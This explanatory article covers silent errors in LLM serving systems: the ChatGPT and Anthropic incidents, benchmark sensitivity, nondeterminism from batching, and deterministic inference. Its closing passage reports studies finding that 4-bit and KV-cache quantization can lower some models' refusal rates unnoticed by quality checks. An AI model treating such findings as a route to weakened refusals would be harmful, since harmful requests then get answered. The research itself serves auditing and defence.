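When a serving system, the hardware and software that runs a finished model for its users, computes the wrong numbers, it may produce obvious nonsense or fluent answers that are only slightly worse than usual. Operators have no loss or reward to monitor, as they would during training, and they usually have no correct answer to compare a reply with. In two incidents that operators later explained publicly, the first signs were complaints from users.

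### ChatGPT writes nonsense

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving long, meaningless replies. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes one that begins "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". Griffin's *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (2024) reports that ChatGPT also mixed Spanish into its English without being asked.

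The cause was an optimization that OpenAI had released that day. A language model represents each token as a number, and according to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the bug was in the step that chooses these numbers. OpenAI's kernels, the small programs that run single operations on a GPU, returned incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. The chosen numbers were only slightly wrong, but even a small error can produce an unrelated word, because tokens with adjacent numbers, such as 5,000 and 5,001, can have unrelated meanings.

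Nonsensical replies are at least easy to notice. OpenAI began investigating at 11:40 p.m., identified the issue seven minutes later, and said ChatGPT was operating normally after about seven and a half hours. It did not say which operation had failed or how many users got bad replies.

In August 2026, some users of xAI's chatbot Grok got strings of unrelated words. A numerical fault could have caused this, but so could something else, since different faults can produce similar symptoms. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presents the phrase "rare temporary generation glitch" as a company statement. But Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* attributes it to the Grok account on X, and points out that a chatbot is a poor source on its own malfunctions.

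### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's incident in August and September 2025 was much harder to recognize, because most replies were normal and three bugs overlapped. The table is based on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, which Anthropic uses alongside NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

| Bug | What went wrong | Claude models | Dates in 2025 |
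|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | from August 5, fix deployed September 4 |
| Output corruption | TPU servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler fault | The program that picks tokens could lose the most likely one | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 12 |

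The routing error made the other two errors harder to find, though it was not itself a numerical fault. At first it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

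A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. If each request independently has a 0.8 percent chance of going wrong, a user who sends 45 requests has about a 30 percent chance of getting at least one bad reply. In this case the bad replies came in clusters, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than average, while others saw nothing unusual.

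A misconfigured optimization corrupted the output. Replies to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

Anthropic took time to work out how many bugs there were. On September 9, its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, the page added Opus 3. Anthropic's September 17 postmortem described three bugs.

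### How the most likely token disappeared

The compiler fault affected top-p sampling, a method that keeps a model from choosing very unlikely tokens. The program sorts the tokens by probability and keeps them, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by probability. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. With a threshold of 0.99, the program keeps the first four, which add up to 0.995, and never chooses the fifth.

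Claude's models are too large for one chip, so different chips hold different parts of the list of probabilities and must exchange data to sort it. Anthropic's software computed the probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that does this work is built for FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the software into TPU instructions, may therefore convert some operations to FP32 to make them faster. A setting that permits this is on by default.

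Only some of the operations used the higher precision, so two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could disagree, and the token sometimes dropped out altogether. In a simplified example, which is not Anthropic's actual code, the highest score is 20.05, which BF16 stores as 20.00. One operation finds the maximum in FP32 and gets 20.05. The next searches the BF16 scores for tokens that reach this maximum and rejects the best token because its score is stored as 20.00.

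Anthropic first noticed the problem in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the system chooses each token, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. Engineers added a workaround for this case.

In August 2025, they traced the problem to mixed precision and found that the compiler was behaving as designed. On August 26, they released a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. They removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

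The workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the program found the *k* most likely tokens with an approximate top-k operation. This operation may miss some tokens near the bottom of that list, which hardly matters because they are so unlikely. But a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, including lists without the most likely token.

Losing that token can turn a near-certain answer into a guess. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 97 percent and the program removes it, the program has to choose among the words that shared the remaining 3 percent. The probability of picking a wrong word can then rise from 0.5 percent to about 17 percent for that word.

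The fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behavior also changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers eventually isolated the fault in a short program that gave correct results on a CPU.

Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems with Opus 3 that were consistent with the bug. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there too as a precaution. They then found that exact top-k no longer slowed the system heavily, as it once had, so they switched to it and moved some more operations to FP32. These changes made the system slightly less efficient.

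### What a benchmark can miss

Anthropic's usual checks before a release include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial with a small group of users. These did not reveal the decline users were reporting, partly because a benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions and so varies by chance.

Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and a fault ruins 1 percent of its replies at random. The expected score falls to 0.99 × 80, or 79.2 percent, a drop of 0.8 points. The standard error, which measures the typical chance variation of a score, is

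$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.013$$

for a score $p$ on $N$ = 1,000 questions. That is about 1.3 points, so the drop is smaller than the ordinary uncertainty. Comparing two separate scores is worse still, because both vary. The standard error of their difference is about 1.8 points.

A fixed set of questions allows a better test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing the old and new systems question by question. The test counts only flips, the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which system is better. If the new system is no worse, a flip should be as likely to favor it as to favor the old one.

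In the example, the fault ruins ten of 1,000 replies, eight of which would have been correct. If nothing else changed, eight scores would flip, all from right to wrong. If a harmless change flipped eight scores, the chance that all of them would go from right to wrong is 1 in 256. But scores also flip for other reasons. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1-8B unchanged, and then with different software, a different number of GPUs and an older type of GPU. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of the scores flipped, although none of these changes made the model measurably worse.

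Suppose harmless variation flips 2 percent of the scores, or about 20 in 1,000, making half of them better and half worse. With the fault included, 18 scores get worse and 10 get better. Chance alone would produce a split at least that bad about 9 percent of the time, so 1,000 questions are still too few. With 5,000 questions, the split is 90 to 50, and the probability of a split at least that bad by chance is below 1 in 1,000.

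The table gives the standard error of the difference for both methods in this example. For the second method, it is about $\sqrt{f/N}$, where $f$ is the share of questions that flip, here 2.8 percent. The drop to be detected is 0.8 points.

| Questions | Comparing two separate scores | Comparing question by question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.79 points | 0.53 points |
| 5,000 | 0.80 points | 0.24 points |
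| 20,000 | 0.40 points | 0.12 points |

Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions to detect a drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model's score. They also found signs of a probable bug in the generation program vLLM. A compressed version of the model scored 17.7 percent in vLLM, while the original scored 57.2 percent. The drop was much smaller in a spot check with different software, so compression alone could not explain the low score in vLLM.

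Large tests take a lot of compute, but many of their questions are unnecessary. Of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, 5,604 never flipped in ten slightly randomized runs of one model. Removing them nearly halved the test and kept most of the flips between compressed versions of the model and the original.

All these calculations assume that the benchmark triggers the fault as often as users do. The compiler fault depended on batch size, so a test run at other batch sizes could have missed it no matter how many questions it contained. According to Anthropic, Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes. A wrong token in the middle of a long solution may leave the final answer correct, so the benchmark records no error.

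User reports were also hard to interpret because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the mixture looked like random variation. Engineers often could not examine the failures because Anthropic's privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to the routine traffic change.

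### Silent errors in public serving software

In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 929 bugs in five serving programs and found that more than 35 percent had symptoms other than a crash. They suggest testing replies for incorrectly encoded characters, incoherent text, inconsistent answers, abnormal lengths and repetition.

In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the public issue trackers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, and analyzed the 70 that developers had closed.

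The most common symptom, at 43.8 percent, was a lower benchmark score with text that looked normal. Other errors produced gibberish or endless repetition, or gave different results for identical inputs. Some broke the format of the output, so that other programs could not read it. The causes were spread fairly evenly:

| Cause | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 30.6% | errors in the serving program's own logic |
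| Model implementation | 25.5% | a wrongly built or configured model |
| Kernels | 24.5% | errors in the programs for single GPU operations |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | rounding problems in code with no logical defect |

These percentages don't work out to whole numbers of errors out of 70, so some errors probably count under more than one cause. About a fifth came from precision alone. In one case, a program kept a running total in BF16 and its rounding errors built up, much as they do when summing the harmonic series. The sample also leaves out silent errors that no user noticed or reported, which are likely to be subtler.

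A bug with Gemma 3 in vLLM shows how plausible a wrong answer can look. Some of Gemma's layers let each token attend only to a sliding window of recent text, while others let it attend to all of the earlier text. vLLM applied the window to every layer. On a word problem about a food order, the model running in the reference software added 15, 3 and 2 to get 20 dollars for the food, and gave a total of 29 dollars. With the bug, it worked out the same three prices correctly, but then added 15, 15 and 15 and gave a total of 100 dollars. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by nearly 30 percent. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

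### How EKKA finds the faulty component

In about half of these cases, developers already compare the faulty program with one they trust. EKKA automates this comparison. It runs the same prompts through both programs and records the output of every component. The trusted program is usually Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is slower but simpler.

The two programs divide the work differently, so their outputs do not correspond one to one. For example, vLLM computes queries, keys and values in a single operation, while Transformers uses three. A language model reads both programs, matches the components and writes short pieces of code that convert the outputs to the same form.

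EKKA then has to separate bugs from rounding. For each component, it calculates the error ratio

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $X_T$ is the tested program's output, $X_R$ is the reference program's output in the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the reference output in FP32. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The denominator measures how much error low precision causes on its own. If the reference output is off by 0.02 in BF16 and the tested output is also off by 0.02, the ratio is 1 and rounding can explain the error. If the tested output is off by 0.34, the ratio is 17, which is the value that Gu and colleagues measured for the faulty attention operation in Gemma 3.

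The limit for the ratios is 1.5. In tests on working software, 99 percent of the ratios for each model were at or below 1.41, while the faulty components in nine reproduced bugs had ratios between 3.13 and about 1,094. Later components inherit the error, so EKKA looks for the first component after which the ratios stay high. A single high ratio followed immediately by normal ones usually means that the outputs were badly aligned.

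Gu and colleagues tested EKKA on 17 known bugs, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model. A diagnosis counted as correct if the faulty component was among the top three suspects. EKKA succeeded 80 percent of the time on the first attempt and found 88 percent of the bugs within five attempts. On nine of the bugs, its first-attempt success rate was 84 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent for two general coding agents. A diagnosis cost about 30 dollars. EKKA also diagnosed four unresolved errors, and the developers confirmed all four.

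These results apply to bugs that are relatively easy to reproduce. Gu and colleagues left out bugs that needed particular hardware, very large models or unusual combinations of requests. EKKA also needs a correct reference and an error that appears reliably, so it is not suited to defective chips or to faults that depend on the timing of requests. The compiler fault at Anthropic would probably have been difficult for it too, since recording intermediate values might have made the fault disappear.

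### The same complaints with correct arithmetic

In spring 2026, Anthropic again received many complaints about declining quality, this time about its coding tool, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported canceled subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The complaints resembled those of 2025, but the explanation was different. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces them to three changes in the product around the model:

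- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking times could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
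- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic found no fault in the system that runs the model. The model lacked context or had unhelpful instructions, so checking its arithmetic would have revealed no errors.

As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent, and Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce it at first. User reports that a model has become worse are therefore weak evidence of the cause. Sending the same full input directly to the model, without the product around it, would help distinguish the two kinds of failure. If the replies are still worse than before, the fault is probably in the serving system or the model.

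### What operators now check

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which should catch faults like the output corruption. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Testing those systems matters because some faults depend on real conditions such as batch size. Anthropic also planned to build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening its privacy rules.

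OpenAI took a similar approach in October 2025, after complaints about its coding tool Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and compared user retention across hardware and software versions. It also had all OpenAI employees use the same setup as customers.

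The investigation found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it without saying whether the arithmetic was at fault. The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug made the model switch languages mid-reply in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

A fault that rare would lower an 80 percent benchmark score by at most 0.2 points, even if it ruined every affected reply. Searching for foreign characters is a much more sensitive test, because they almost never appear in a normal English answer. That search would miss a fault that replaces one ordinary English word with another, so finding such a fault still depends on large paired evaluations or on comparing intermediate values with a trusted reference.

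## Why do the same weights give different answers to the same prompt?

The same weights can give different answers because a server's rounding depends on how many requests it is processing at once. This happens even when the chips and software are working correctly and the model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. It also makes real faults harder to find, because two runs that give different answers may both be working properly.

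### How other people's requests change a reply

A server groups requests from many users into a batch to multiply them all by the same weights in one operation. The GPU divides the resulting matrix into tiles and gives each tile to one of its cores. A result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, occupies 64 cores, but a large GPU has more than 100. To use the idle cores when a batch is small, the kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add up the partial sums. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

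In most fast kernels, a request's result can depend on which other requests share its batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, identified this lack of batch invariance as the main reason that servers give inconsistent replies.

The same weights can give different answers to the same prompt because the load on the server varies, and users can neither see nor control that load. A common earlier explanation was that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. But the forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation that depends on which core finishes first. When Horace He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit.

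He then ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B with greedy decoding. The model wrote 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same.

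### When two tokens nearly tie

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a near-tie that rounding reversed. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

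The table uses invented logits to show how such a swap can happen.

| Batch | Token | Logit before rounding | Logit in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | know | 20.07 | 20.125 |
| Small | have | 20.05 | 20 |
| Large | know | 20.05 | 20 |
| Large | have | 20.07 | 20.125 |

Rounding in earlier layers has moved each logit by only 0.02, or one part in a thousand. The final rounding amplifies this small change, so "know" has a clearly higher logit than "have" in the small batch and a clearly lower one in the large batch.

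In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512, but most pairs diverged quickly after the first difference.

Khatri saw earlier divergence. Changing the batch size made 25 percent of the replies diverge by token 20 in BF16, compared with 3.6 percent in FP16 and none in FP32. Khatri gave the models raw text without the usual chat format, which probably caused more near-ties between candidate tokens.

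Longer replies are more likely to diverge because each token is another chance for the model to pick a different one. If the chance is one in 1,000 per token, 39 percent of 500-token replies will diverge, and practically all 10,000-token replies will.

### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations, in percentage points, for a model that reasons at length and one that does not. MATH500 is a set of 500 math problems.

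| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points and the 9.15 points amount to about three answers. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of the reasoning model's BF16 replies diverged somewhere, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. Most of the changed replies must have stayed right or wrong as before, or the changes canceled out. Reply length was less stable. On AIME, its standard deviation for the same problem averaged about 9,000 tokens.

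Averaging over many runs removes most of this variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens randomly and averaged 64 runs, the reasoning model's AIME score in BF16 varied by only 0.37 points across six combinations of batch size and GPU count. They recommend averaging several runs with random sampling or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

Load alone has a smaller effect on easier questions. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, and its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 GSM8K problems (2.5 percent).

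### Making the rounding errors smaller

*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the error to the points where one kernel rounds its FP32 result to 16 bits and passes it to the next. The errors grow as they move through the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested five models on 4,500 questions from medicine, law and finance, using three types of GPU. The table gives the percentage of answers that differed from those of an FP32 reference. HEAL is their own method.

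| Model | BF16 | FP16 | HEAL | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.70 | 4.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.03 | 3.84 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.18 | 4.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.53 | 3.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.90 | 6.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

They describe a threshold of accumulated error, below which answers hardly ever flip and above which flips rise steeply, but their averages suggest a more gradual relationship. In Qwen3-14B, FP16 reduced the mean squared error in the last internal values to a fiftieth of its BF16 level, but only halved the share of flipped answers. HEAL reduced the error to a hundred-thousandth and flips to about a hundredth. A gradual relationship would make sense if each question has its own threshold, set by the gap between its two best answers.

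HEAL gains precision by splitting a number into two FP16 numbers, a main part and a remainder. In decimal, with three digits per part, 1.23456 would become 1.23 and 0.00456. The GPU multiplies both parts by the weights on its fast 16-bit circuits and adds the results. HEAL stores attention's queries, keys and values as scaled 16-bit whole numbers, so the model needs almost no extra memory.

The extra multiplications still take time. For Qwen3-14B on an H100 GPU, each token took 42 milliseconds in BF16, 92 with HEAL and 547 in FP32. HEAL took 116 percent longer than BF16 on average across the three GPU types. It made the answers agree across GPUs from both NVIDIA and AMD, but did not make them systematically more accurate.

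### A medical model on one GPU and on two

Developers often test a model with one program on a single GPU and then serve it with another program on several GPUs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how this can affect medical models in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*. In one example, the single-GPU version correctly labeled an abdominal CT scan, but a two-GPU version with the same weights labeled it a chest X-ray.

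The highest disagreement rates, 21 to 98 percent of images depending on the model and the serving software, came from images that an algorithm had slightly altered to make the two versions disagree. These rates show how easy it is to find sensitive inputs near ordinary ones, not how often the two versions would disagree in a clinic.

Wang and colleagues measured natural disagreement only on a text model, HuatuoGPT2-7B. Moving it from one GPU to two changed its output on about 25 percent of questions in each of two sets and 46 percent in a third. They did not determine which outputs were medically correct. The two setups also ran different software, so a bug in either could explain part of the difference.

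One remedy was to use higher precision only for the layers that amplified the differences most. The search for sensitive images then succeeded 21 percent of the time on average, down from 56 percent, but for one model served with vLLM the rate only fell from 93 to 86 percent.

### When a mismatch no longer proves a fault

An ordinary server does not fix the order of its operations, so the replay methods that find defective chips in training would raise constant false alarms there. If harmless rounding changes 30 percent of long replies and a defective chip corrupts one reply in 10,000, repeating a million requests would produce about 300,000 mismatches, only about 100 of them from the chip.

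One solution is to measure how large harmless differences normally are and look for larger ones. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares a server's results with a full-precision reference. Rounding alone should produce a stable range of distances, while a substituted model or a much coarser number format should produce larger distances. *DiFR* (2025) compares the generated tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. It detected simulated bugs and could recognize a model stored in 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Such methods suit faults that affect many tokens, but a rare, small error could stay within the normal range.

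The checker can also reproduce the server's rounding exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports correctly predicting the exact outputs of four types of NVIDIA GPU. With a checker like this, even a single differing bit can indicate a fault, because differences in rounding no longer cause mismatches.

The third solution is to make the server itself deterministic, so that the same request should give identical bits at any batch size. Gond and colleagues point out that this helps developers find bugs that appear only with certain batches. Anthropic's compiler fault was one such bug, since it depended on batch size. But a deterministic server with faulty software can still return the same wrong answer every time.

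### What vLLM and SGLang offer

Both of these serving programs have a deterministic mode that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as beta and lists the models its developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* recommends its mode for reinforcement learning, testing and production. Both modes also work with random sampling if the user supplies a seed.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the two modes by comparing logits bit for bit. They varied the batch, how the server split a long prompt, and its reuse of stored results. They also compared the logits for a generated token with those for the same position when the text was part of the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode also passed them all with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated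 text and prompt text.

On Gemma-3-4B, both modes failed some comparisons in every category. With one attention kernel, results matched in 193 of 296 comparisons that changed only the batch when vLLM's mode was on, compared with 70 in standard mode. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. But an operator who assumed that the mode worked for every model could mistake a mismatch for a hardware fault and spend days looking for a defective chip.

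Deterministic modes are also slower, though estimates of the slowdown vary widely. The table converts the estimates to speeds relative to the same program in standard mode, with standard mode as 1.

| Source | System | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | vLLM with He's kernels, one GPU | 1.6 |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang, one GPU | 1.3 on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang, 11 requests at once | 2.2 |
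| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang, four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM, four GPUs | 2.8 to 10.3 |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent, four GPUs | 1.04 to 1.17 |

SGLang's own developers report the lowest figure for it in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, whereas Xin and colleagues served models of 30 and 70 billion parameters under varying loads. Larger models run on several GPUs, which must combine their results in a fixed order, and this adds overhead.

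Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few settings that would otherwise change with the batch, such as how attention splits its sums. A standard kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 or leave them whole, depending on the load. With a fixed part size of 256, the kernel always makes three parts of 256 and one of 232. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to fixed sizes and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

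### Should determinism be the default?

Gond and colleagues argue that determinism should apply only to the requests that need it. In their test of SGLang, one request that needed determinism forced the other ten in its batch through slower kernels, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then, only for requests that need determinism, recomputes them in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back.

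They also argue that creative tasks benefit from variety. This objection is weaker, because a deterministic server can produce varied replies from different random seeds and still reproduce each one.

Speed is a serious objection to the modes that vLLM and SGLang offer now, since an operator might need several times as many GPUs. The objection would largely disappear if other operators could match Detent's results. However, Detent needs tuning for each kind of traffic, and settings tuned for one kind can make another take about four times as long. Its guarantee also covers only one combination of hardware, software and settings, so a company that serves the same model on several kinds of chip would still get different rounding on each.

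Until deterministic inference has less overhead, operators could reserve it for finding faults, for example by replaying a small random sample of requests. It is less suitable for predicting what users will see if the live service runs in standard mode, because a deterministic test covers only one of the many ways the server may round. Repeating the test at several batch sizes would give a better estimate.

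## Does storing a model in fewer bits change what it refuses?

Storing a model in fewer bits, called quantization, can change what it refuses, but not in a consistent direction. Some quantized copies of chat models comply with more harmful requests than the original, others comply with fewer, and many show no measurable change. Quantization changes the model's weights, unlike batch size, which affects only the rounding during a calculation. A quantized copy is therefore a slightly different model from the one its developers tested.

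### Rounding to sixteen levels

Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which take up about a quarter of the original's memory. Often a third party makes the copy with a single command. A basic method divides the weights into small groups and rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

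Here $N$ is the number of bits and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group. Four bits give sixteen levels, from $-8\Delta$ to $7\Delta$. In this invented group of five weights, the largest has a size of 0.80, so the step $\Delta$ is 0.1.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.58 |
| Level | −8 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Value in the copy | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
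| Rounding error | 0 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

The copy stores the levels and one step size for the whole group. With 8 bits, the step would be 0.00625, sixteen times finer.

This process triggers no warnings, and the copy loads normally and writes fluent text. People who make or use such copies usually check that a copy is nearly as capable as the original, but few check whether it still refuses the same requests.

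### Audits that disagree

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quality check is enough to detect a drop in refusals. It compared 45 compressed copies of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, with more precise versions of the same models. In ten copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality changed by no more than about 2 points.

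Seven of the ten came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. A GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had the same quality score as the original, but its refusal rate was 21 points lower. The largest drop in refusal rate, 68 points, was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by more than 8 points. An operator might have investigated such a large rise in quality, so the 3B copy is better evidence that a quality check can miss the problem. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models.

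In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (June 2026), Prasad and Pal tested nine models and found that for seven of them, 4-bit AWQ copies complied with harmful requests no more often than the originals. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe of the nine before quantization, where the success rate of attacks rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Prasad and Pal consider ordinary quantization reasonable for models with strong safety training.

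An earlier study, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), found that 8-bit copies kept their safety behavior while 4-bit weights tended to weaken it.

Refusals can also change when the weights stay the same. Serving programs keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and storing this cache in fewer bits saves memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. They found no number of bits that was safe for every model.

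### Changed labels without a changed rate

An audit can mistake ordinary instability for an effect of quantization. To address this, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, November 2026) first measured the effect of an almost harmless change, storing the models in 8 bits. The 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B served as the null, the comparison that should show no effect.

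The 8-bit copies assigned almost the same likelihood to reference text as the originals. They still wrote different replies to most of 562 harmful requests, because a tiny change in the weights can reverse a near-tie between two tokens. A judge model labeled each reply as harmful or harmless, and its labels for the original's reply and the copy's reply differed on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of the requests in the three models. But about as many replies became harmful as became harmless, so the share of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within chance variation.

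Churn is the share of labels that change, and shift is the change in the overall rate of harmful replies. For the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, 68 replies became harmful and 33 became harmless. The churn was 101 out of 562, or 18.0 percent, and the shift was (68 − 33) / 562, or 6.2 percentage points. A single request that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore weak evidence that quantization has damaged refusal.

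High churn also makes small audits unreliable. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest shift that a comparison can reliably detect. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detection, it is about

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{c}{m}}$$

where $c$ is the churn and $m$ is the number of prompts. With a churn of 18 percent, an audit of 100 prompts can detect a shift of about 12 points, and one of 562 prompts can detect about 5. Kadadekar used about 100 harmful requests per copy, so the smallest drops in that audit are close to the limit. Drops of 20 points or more are too large to explain this way.

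### Two shifts in opposite directions

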